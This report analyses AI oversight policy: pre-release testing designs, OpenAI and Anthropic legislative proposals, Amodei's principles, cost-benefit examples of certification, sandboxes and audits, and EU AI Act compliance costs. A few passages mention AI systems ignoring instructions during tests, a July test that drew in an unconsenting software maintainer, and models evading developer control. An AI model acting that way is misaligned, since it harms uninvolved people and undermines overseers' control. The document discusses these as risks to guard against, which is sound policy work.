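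Supervised testing needs containment that works even if the model ignores its instructions. Testers could give the model a copy of the software project on an isolated network, with simulated people to answer its messages. If a test needs the real internet, they could require a person's approval before the model posts or creates accounts, and agree in advance what will end the test. An isolated copy is less realistic, so the model may behave differently. It is still the better place to start when the safeguards are off, because a test on the real internet can involve people who never agreed to take part, as the July test did with the software maintainer.

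### Four ways to stop a release

A test protects the public only if somebody acts on the result. Proposals differ on who acts and on what happens when the testers run out of time.

| Design | Who decides | If testers find a serious danger | If they don't finish in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test that only informs | The developer | The developer may still release the model, but has to answer for it publicly | Depends on the law |
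| Test with a deadline | The developer, once the deadline has passed | Depends on whether the testers can also block | Release proceeds |
| Court order | A judge, at an agency's request | The agency sues to stop the model | The agency can sue over the missing test, if the law allows |
| Agency ban | The agency, subject to appeal | The agency blocks the model | The agency can make the developer wait, if the law allows |

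OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, published on 2 June 2026, combines the first two. Once CAISSI had enough expertise and staff, developers would have to let it evaluate the most capable models before public release. The centre could recommend changes but couldn't block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If the centre missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

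Khan compares this to a well-funded government red team with a disclosure requirement. She thinks publicity and later liability are enough for most risks, but not for catastrophes, which neither can undo. The deadline makes this worse, because the rule is weakest when the centre is busiest. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and CAISSI has one team that needs a month per model. It can test 12 of the 20, and the other eight are released untested. A developer that expected a bad result could even time its release for a busy month.

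Khan suggests matching the centre's funding to its workload or giving it a limited extension when it misses a deadline. She also thinks OpenAI's design has a legitimate purpose, which is to prevent a single government censor from deciding what companies may release. The proposal would have private firms do further assessments, but Khan points out that because there are only about five leading developers, the government could do this work itself, perhaps sooner and more independently.

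In an invented example, testers finish on time for 60% of dangerous models and detect the danger in 70% of those, and developers hold back 80% of the models they are warned about. This stops 34% of dangerous models (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8). A power to block releases would raise that to 42%, while making every release wait for the test, without a power to block, would raise it to 56%. If developers heeded only 30% of warnings, 13% of dangerous models would be stopped. A power to block would still raise that to 42%, but making releases wait would raise it only to 21%. The power to block is therefore most valuable when developers ignore warnings, and removing the deadline is most valuable when testers are slow.

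Both changes have drawbacks. If the test wrongly fails one sound model in 20, making it binding would keep about one useful model a year off the market in this industry. If the test were only advisory, a developer could overrule a result it knew to be mistaken. If a release has to wait for an underfunded agency, the delay could be long.

### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's framework, published eight days after OpenAI's, includes options for stopping a dangerous model. An agency could act on any of four grounds:

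1. The developer hasn't completed and published the required reports or outside evaluation.
2. The evaluator wasn't qualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator didn't get enough time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem. In extreme cases, it could require the developer to restrict a model already in use.

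Anthropic also offers legislators several ways to prevent abuse of these powers. One would require the agency to go to court for every remedy, with a faster procedure or temporary measures when a catastrophe is imminent. The temporary measures would lapse if a court didn't uphold them within a set time. Another would let the agency act only on the four grounds above, not on its own view of the risk. The agency would also have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge its decisions in court.

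The court option would protect a company against the political pressure that worries Londoño. But an ordinary lawsuit could last longer than the few months that separate the leading companies. A temporary halt of, say, 30 days, which a judge must then confirm or lift, seems a reasonable compromise.

The limit on the agency's own judgement is harder to defend. Suppose the evaluator finds no serious risk, but the agency knows from classified intelligence that a terrorist group has the one ingredient the model's advice would help it use. If the evaluator was qualified and had enough access, none of the four grounds applies. Anthropic suggests that a government body could eventually run the evaluations itself. That would solve this problem, but CAISSI would need far more staff.

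The timing is also looser than in OpenAI's proposal. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an outside evaluator would regularly review the latest one. The framework does not require the evaluator to finish examining a new model before its release. A dangerous model could therefore be on sale for months before the fourth ground applied, unless the developer's own assessment had revealed the danger.

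### The bills in Congress

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with some congressional offices. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the results, and that the bill would override some state AI laws.

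The word "imminent" makes this power much narrower than the one in the June framework, which used the words "significant risk". If a model could teach a novice to make a biological weapon but nobody was known to be trying, the developer could argue that the risk was significant but not imminent.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. This could happen if a narrow federal power replaced state laws that might have gone further. Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the company was on the defensive, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that it promised to revise the text.

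Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put the June framework into legal language and didn't include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not satisfied, arguing that circulating a bill shows what a company is prepared to accept. The objection is fair because legislators often weaken a bill further as they negotiate.

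Hashim considers the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, much stronger than Anthropic's draft. In June the two representatives had also released a draft of a Great American AI Act, which included incident reporting and, by Khan's reading, about $100 million a year for the testing centre. That is ten times the centre's current budget, but Khan expects expert staff to remain scarce because companies pay more.

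Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) describes federal legislation as largely stalled but says this might change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November goes further than the leaked bill. Amodei names five elements that a federal law should contain, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, quotes the details:

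1. Risk assessments: a company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing: government agencies, or private organisations they license, carry out compulsory tests.
3. Embedded evaluators: outsiders work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
4. A speed limit: a much more capable model may not help to improve future models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.
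5. Pacing the frontier: the overall speed of development depends on progress in safety. One measure Amodei favours is to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

He would let the government block internal training and use as well as public releases, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. That power would cover the period before release, when the visa applications happened. States could go beyond the federal law in most areas, whereas the leaked bill would have overridden some state rules.

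Embedded evaluators could see things a visiting evaluator would miss. Under the June framework, an evaluator reads the company's unredacted reports, uses its most capable models and asks questions. An embedded evaluator with an employee's access might also notice that engineers had switched off a monitoring tool to meet a deadline. Embedded evaluators would judge whether the company's safety measures are adequate and check that they work as described. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and the White House accord encourages other companies to take similar steps.

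Evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may come to share their view of what is safe, as sandbox officials might. Rotating evaluators between companies would help. They would also need to be able to report directly to whoever has the power to block a model, because access alone doesn't let them stop a release.

Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the speed limit, an experimental 14-day wait after it trains each model that advances the frontier. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

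### Regulatory capture, or too little too late?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out small ones. In a post quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argued that big developers can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules wouldn't work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

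The cost argument has some merit. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only 0.1% for one earning $20 billion. A start-up would face this cost just as it began to compete with the leaders. The argument about small custom models is weaker, because a law with coverage thresholds like those in Anthropic's framework would exempt most of their makers. That exemption would leave a gap, though, because safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter.

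Capture could also happen less visibly, through the design of the tests. Under OpenAI's proposal, the government would develop its tests with the developers and rely partly on measurements they supply. Khan warns that whoever defines the measure of dangerous progress in effect decides what the law prohibits. She accepts that the government needs the companies' expertise, but wants a public body to write the final methods, publish them and have independent experts check them. Company influence over the tests seems a more serious problem than the fixed costs, which a legislature could reduce with subsidies or fees that rise with revenue.

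Other critics think the plan is too weak. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, supports the first three principles and wants the government to have the power to block models. But he doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He also used the group's model of AI progress to estimate how much time the other measures would gain:

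| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continues | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By the same model, the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is somewhat too low. The effect is small because the company's researchers keep working during the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The estimate and Amodei's view can both be right, because a company may lose much of its lead in a delay that hardly slows the technology. These estimates are all medians of very wide ranges, so they are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting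 dates.

The deeper disagreement is about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he opposes a pause because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. Lifland thinks safety will take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Mowshowitz calls even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". If they are right, testing each model before release would still catch some dangerous ones, but a law that binds only American companies could not provide enough time to make AI safe.

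## Which approach suits which AI system, and at what cost?

Most AI systems can't cause a catastrophe, so a regulator has to decide how much checking each one is worth. Suppose a company wants to sell a system that renews prescriptions, like the one in Utah's trial. The figures here are invented. There is a 5% chance that the system has a dangerous fault, which would do $400 million of harm if nobody stopped it. Blocking a sound system would lose $50 million in benefits.

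### Three checks on one system

Without a check, the expected harm is 5% of $400 million, or $20 million. As in the earlier screening formula, a check is worth the harm it prevents, minus the value of the sound systems it blocks and the costs of delay and testing.

- Certification happens before any patient uses the system. It finds 60% of faults and wrongly blocks 10% of sound systems.
- A sandbox lets 1% of patients use the system first. It finds 80% of faults, because real patients reveal problems that laboratory tests miss, and wrongly blocks 5% of sound systems.
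- A later audit causes no delay. It finds 50% of faults, but only after half the harm has happened, and wrongly blocks 5% of sound systems.

| $ million | Certification | Sandbox | Later audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 0.6 × 20 = 12 | 0.8 × 0.99 × 20 = 15.84 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 20 = 5 |
| Loss from blocking sound systems | 0.95 × 0.1 × 50 = 4.75 | 0.95 × 0.05 × 50 = 2.375 | 0.95 × 0.05 × 50 = 2.375 |
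| Delay | 10 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Testing, supervision or audit | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Net result | −3.75 | +1.565 | +1.625 |

Certification is worse than no check here. The sandbox and the audit are almost equal in money terms, but the audit still leaves an expected $15 million of harm to patients, compared with about $4 million for the sandbox. A regulator that gives more weight to injuries than to lost sales should choose the sandbox.

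### When the first use can do the damage

Now suppose the system is a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, instead of a prescription system, and the fault would cause $40 billion of harm the first time anyone used the model. Certification prevents 0.05 × 0.6 × $40 billion, or $1.2 billion, of expected harm. After the same costs of $15.75 million, the net gain is about $1.18 billion. The sandbox still costs about $14.3 million and the later audit about $3.4 million, but neither prevents any harm, because the harm is done before anyone can react.

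Certification isn't good enough either. It misses 40% of faults, so a system that passes still has a 2.3% chance of being dangerous. The expected harm from releasing it is about $914 million, compared with a benefit of $50 million. Refusing every system of this kind would gain $1.95 billion, more than certification does, though in the original example it would lose $27.5 million.

In the catastrophic case, release is worthwhile only if the certifier finds about 98% of faults. Five independent checks as good as the first would achieve this, but together they would block 41% of sound systems. It may be easier to remove the dangerous ability from the model.

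### What the ranking depends on

The ranking in the original example changes easily. This table changes one assumption at a time and gives the net result in millions of dollars:

| | Certification | Sandbox | Later audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | −3.75 | +1.57 | +1.63 |
| 2% chance of a fault | −11.10 | −8.01 | −1.45 |
| 10% chance of a fault | +8.50 | +17.53 | +6.75 |
| Delay costs half as much | +1.25 | +6.52 | +1.63 |
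| The sandbox finds only 60% of faults | −3.75 | −2.40 | +1.63 |
| The audit comes after three-quarters of the harm | −3.75 | +1.57 | −0.88 |

Certification, audits and sandboxes are all worth their cost if faults are common, with sandboxes clearly the best, but none is if faults are rare enough. Delay matters much more than the price of the tests. Certification would still make a loss even if testing were free, but cutting the delay by 40% would make it worthwhile.

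The sandbox's 80% detection rate depends on the size of the trial. If a million patients would eventually use the system, the trial includes 10,000 of them. A trial that size has an 80% chance of revealing at least one injury from a fault that hurts one patient in 6,200. For a fault that hurts one in 50,000, the chance is only 18%.

The example may also understate the audit's value. It counts the full $50 million as lost when the regulator wrongly withdraws a sound system, although patients have already received some of that benefit. Counting only half would raise the audit's net gain to $2.8 million.

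### Combining the checks

A regulator can give different systems different checks. Suppose it first spends $100,000 reviewing each system's documents. The review flags 80% of faulty systems and 20% of sound ones, and only flagged systems enter the sandbox.

About 23% of systems are flagged, and 17% of those are faulty, compared with 5% of all systems. The sandbox now prevents $12.67 million of expected harm. Its delay and supervision cost only $2.74 million on average, because most systems skip it. After subtracting those costs, the cost of the review, and $0.48 million for sound systems blocked, the net gain is $9.36 million, six times the gain from sending every system through the sandbox.

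Some faulty systems will still reach the market. Auditing every released system would lose about $1.5 million, because so few of them are faulty. Auditing only those with worrying incident reports would instead add $1.1 million, bringing the total gain to about $10.5 million, if such reports arrive for 80% of the faulty systems and 10% of the sound ones.

These gains depend on how well the regulator sorts systems. If the review flagged 23% of systems at random, the first two steps together would gain only about $0.3 million. The calculation also assumes that the checks miss different faults. If the review, the trial and the incident reports all overlook patients with unusual combinations of medicines, using all three helps less.

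The order of checks should depend on who could be hurt. Checks that put nobody at risk, such as reviewing documents and testing on an isolated network, should come first, followed by a limited trial and then full release with monitoring. Audits triggered by incidents only work if someone notices the harm, so they suit medicines better than hiring.

| System | What matters most | Suitable approach |
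|---|---|---|
| Writing assistant | Harm is usually small and visible | Self-declaration and liability |
| Prescription renewals | Harm grows with use, and doctors can catch mistakes | Sandbox, staged release, then audits after incidents |
| Software that ranks job applicants | Applicants rarely know that it treated them unfairly | Outside audits on a fixed schedule |
| Emergency braking | The task is narrow and failures can kill | Certification, with a plan for later changes |
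| Model that could help make a weapon | One misuse could be catastrophic | Isolated testing before release, power to refuse, audits of the developer |

### What compliance costs in Europe

Published estimates of the AI Act's cost vary from about €10,000 to €600,000 per system, mostly because they include different costs. They are also forecasts, since the high-risk rules don't apply yet.

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated that meeting the requirements would cost up to 4–5% of the investment in a high-risk system, and verification another 2–5%. For a system that costs €170,000 to develop, the total would be about €10,000 to €17,000.

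*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), prepared for the Commission, estimates that an outside examination of one AI system would cost €23,000, of which €18,200 would go to the notified body. But a company with 100 employees and no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set up such a system and have one product assessed, plus €71,400 a year to maintain the system. If the company only had to upgrade an existing system, the initial cost would be €117,750 to €174,800.

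The Commission left out the cost of a new quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that including this cost would be misleading because most companies making AI already had such a system. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, included it and warned in his paper that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one product.

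*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by CEPS, the research institute that led the study for the Commission, objects that this figure applies in full only to a company starting from nothing, and that later products cost less. It also rejects the think tank's claim that the Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. That claim applied a 17% overhead to all AI investment, although the study assumed that only about 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. CEPS is right about the €30 billion, but Mueller's figure for a single company is a fair upper estimate for a start-up, the kind of company most likely to have no quality management system.

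DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association, says small firms could face initial costs of up to €319,000 plus €150,000 a year. The first number matches the top of Renda and colleagues' range for a company with 50 employees, but that range already includes the first year's maintenance. The second is about twice their estimate. DIGITALEUROPE also cites initial costs of €600,000, enough to erase 30–40% of a small firm's profit. This number appears to come from a German study. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* lists that study's figures as €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. At least part of the €600,000 recurs every year, so calling it "initial" is misleading.

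The lower estimates also have problems. Renda and colleagues assumed that a company's own staff cost €32 an hour, which most experts at their workshop thought too low for AI specialists. They also did not estimate the cost of delayed launches, the largest cost of certification in the prescription example. A company that loses three months of sales could easily lose more than it pays the notified body.

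Missing standards raise costs further. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that compliance would cost 34% more without harmonised standards, or €68 million to €204 million a year across the EU. The 34% is an average from a survey with 44 responses, and it can only be reproduced by counting the 40% of respondents who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Without them, the average would be about 57%. The sample is too small for either number to be reliable, but an increase is plausible because a company without a standard has to work out for itself what evidence is enough.

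### Are there enough assessors?

The Commission's assumptions imply that up to 7,425 companies in the EU develop high-risk AI. Most will assess their own systems, but Renda and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of the work involved if the Commission required outside assessment for all of them.

A notified body needs about 53 hours to examine an ordinary AI system, and two or three times as long for a complex one. The first audit of a company's quality management system takes another 21 to 42 working days. If every company had one ordinary system, and an assessor could spend 1,500 hours a year on this work, the first round would need about 1,000 to 1,800 assessors for a year. Yearly repeat audits would need only about 150. Europe would have to train many people for a short peak, unless it spread the start dates over several years.

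Countries have also been slow to designate notified bodies. The European Commission has said that such delays could significantly raise compliance costs and slow innovation.

Public supervisors have too few people as well. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40, according to a New York Times article cited in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from a Czech news site, counts 36 enforcement officials in August 2026 and reports that eight think tanks want 160 by 2030. The site expects the office to act mainly on complaints because it has so few staff.

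In its 2025 working document, the European Commission expected the AI Office to take over oversight of at least 230 AI systems built on general-purpose models and up to 100 more on large online platforms. It asked for 53 additional staff, including only three to run an EU-level sandbox. Centralising this work requires fewer staff, because the member states would have needed at least 117 to do it separately. But national authorities told the Commission that people with the necessary skills are scarce and that private companies compete to hire them.

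The American testing centre's $10 million budget would pay for five sandbox trials like the one in the prescription example, and its British counterpart's budget would pay for about 40.

### Can an assessment keep up with new models?

An assessment also has to finish while its result still matters. For comparison, Renda and colleagues cite two certificates for IT security products, a French one that takes around three months and a Dutch one that takes up to two.

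A three-month wait for certification may be acceptable for a hospital tool that changes once a year. But if a developer releases a new model every three months, having to wait for certification would make every model reach customers three months late. If the developer could release models before they were certified, each certificate would arrive as the next model came out, when customers were about to stop using the certified one.

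Hiring more assessors shortens the queue but not the time each assessment takes. For models that change quickly, a regulator could have auditors examine the developer's security and governance once a year, and limit the test before each release to the most dangerous abilities. The yearly audit would still be useful for the next model.

### The burden on small firms

Many of these costs are fixed, so they weigh more on small companies. Renda and colleagues give a formula for a company of up to 100 employees with no quality management system:

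total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (employees / 100)

With their figures, the first year with one product works out as follows:

| Employees | Total cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €2,600–4,000 |

The smallest company pays more than six times as much per employee as the largest. The figures probably overstate the smallest company's burden, because they include a full-time employee to oversee the quality system, and the Act lets very small companies use a simplified system. In 2025 the Commission proposed extending this option to all small and medium-sized companies, which it expected to help about 7,000 more of them.

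Cutting assessors' fees would remove only part of the cost. By the same formula, a company with 50 employees that assesses its own product and pays no outside auditors would still spend €156,000 to €231,000, mostly on its own staff and on setting up the systems.

Small firms also have trouble finding out what the law requires. KIBV (2026), the German AI association, quotes a legal technology company that faces about 1,000 pages of rules, more than a small organisation can study systematically. When the Commission asked small firms about their greatest difficulty with the AI Act, 30% named uncertainty about its scope and rules, and 12% named a lack of resources. Clear guidance may therefore help more firms than subsidies would, and it costs much less.

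### Do large companies gain an advantage?

Some firms told Renda and colleagues that they might avoid high-risk AI altogether. The study expects the one-off costs to discourage new entrants more than established companies, which may already have a quality system and can spread its cost over several products. If enough start-ups stay away, customers will have less choice and the remaining companies can charge more.

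Nagrath argues in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (2026) that American technology firms bear the heaviest burden because they are the leading suppliers of AI to the EU. They will probably pay the most in total, but a company that sells the same system to thousands of customers pays little per customer, so the fixed costs are a greater obstacle to a small European competitor. Fines are a more serious concern for large firms. Mills reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (2026) that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover for most violations and 7% for prohibited uses.

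Regulation can also help small firms. The Commission argues that they gain more than large ones from greater public trust in AI, because they can't rely on a famous brand. In interviews for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), companies were broadly positive about the Act and said common rules across Europe create a level playing field. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises studies that count only compliance costs, because they leave out effects on trust and uncertainty.

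Nobody has measured how much extra trust the AI Act will create. The closest evidence in the Commission's 2025 document is a survey by the technology company Cisco, in which 96% of respondents said the benefits of investing in privacy outweighed the costs. The respondents were privacy and security professionals, so they had reason to value their own work. For a company with 50 employees that keeps 20% of its sales as profit, extra trust would have to bring in €1.1 million to €1.6 million in additional sales to cover the company's first-year costs.

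Because oversight burdens small firms, it is better to help them pay for it than to exempt them. A faulty prescription system would do the same $400 million of harm whether its maker had ten employees or 10,000, but the smaller company would be less able to compensate the victims, which makes an outside check more valuable. Governments could subsidise testing, as Singapore has done, or let small firms share a quality management system, as participants in Renda and colleagues' workshop suggested.
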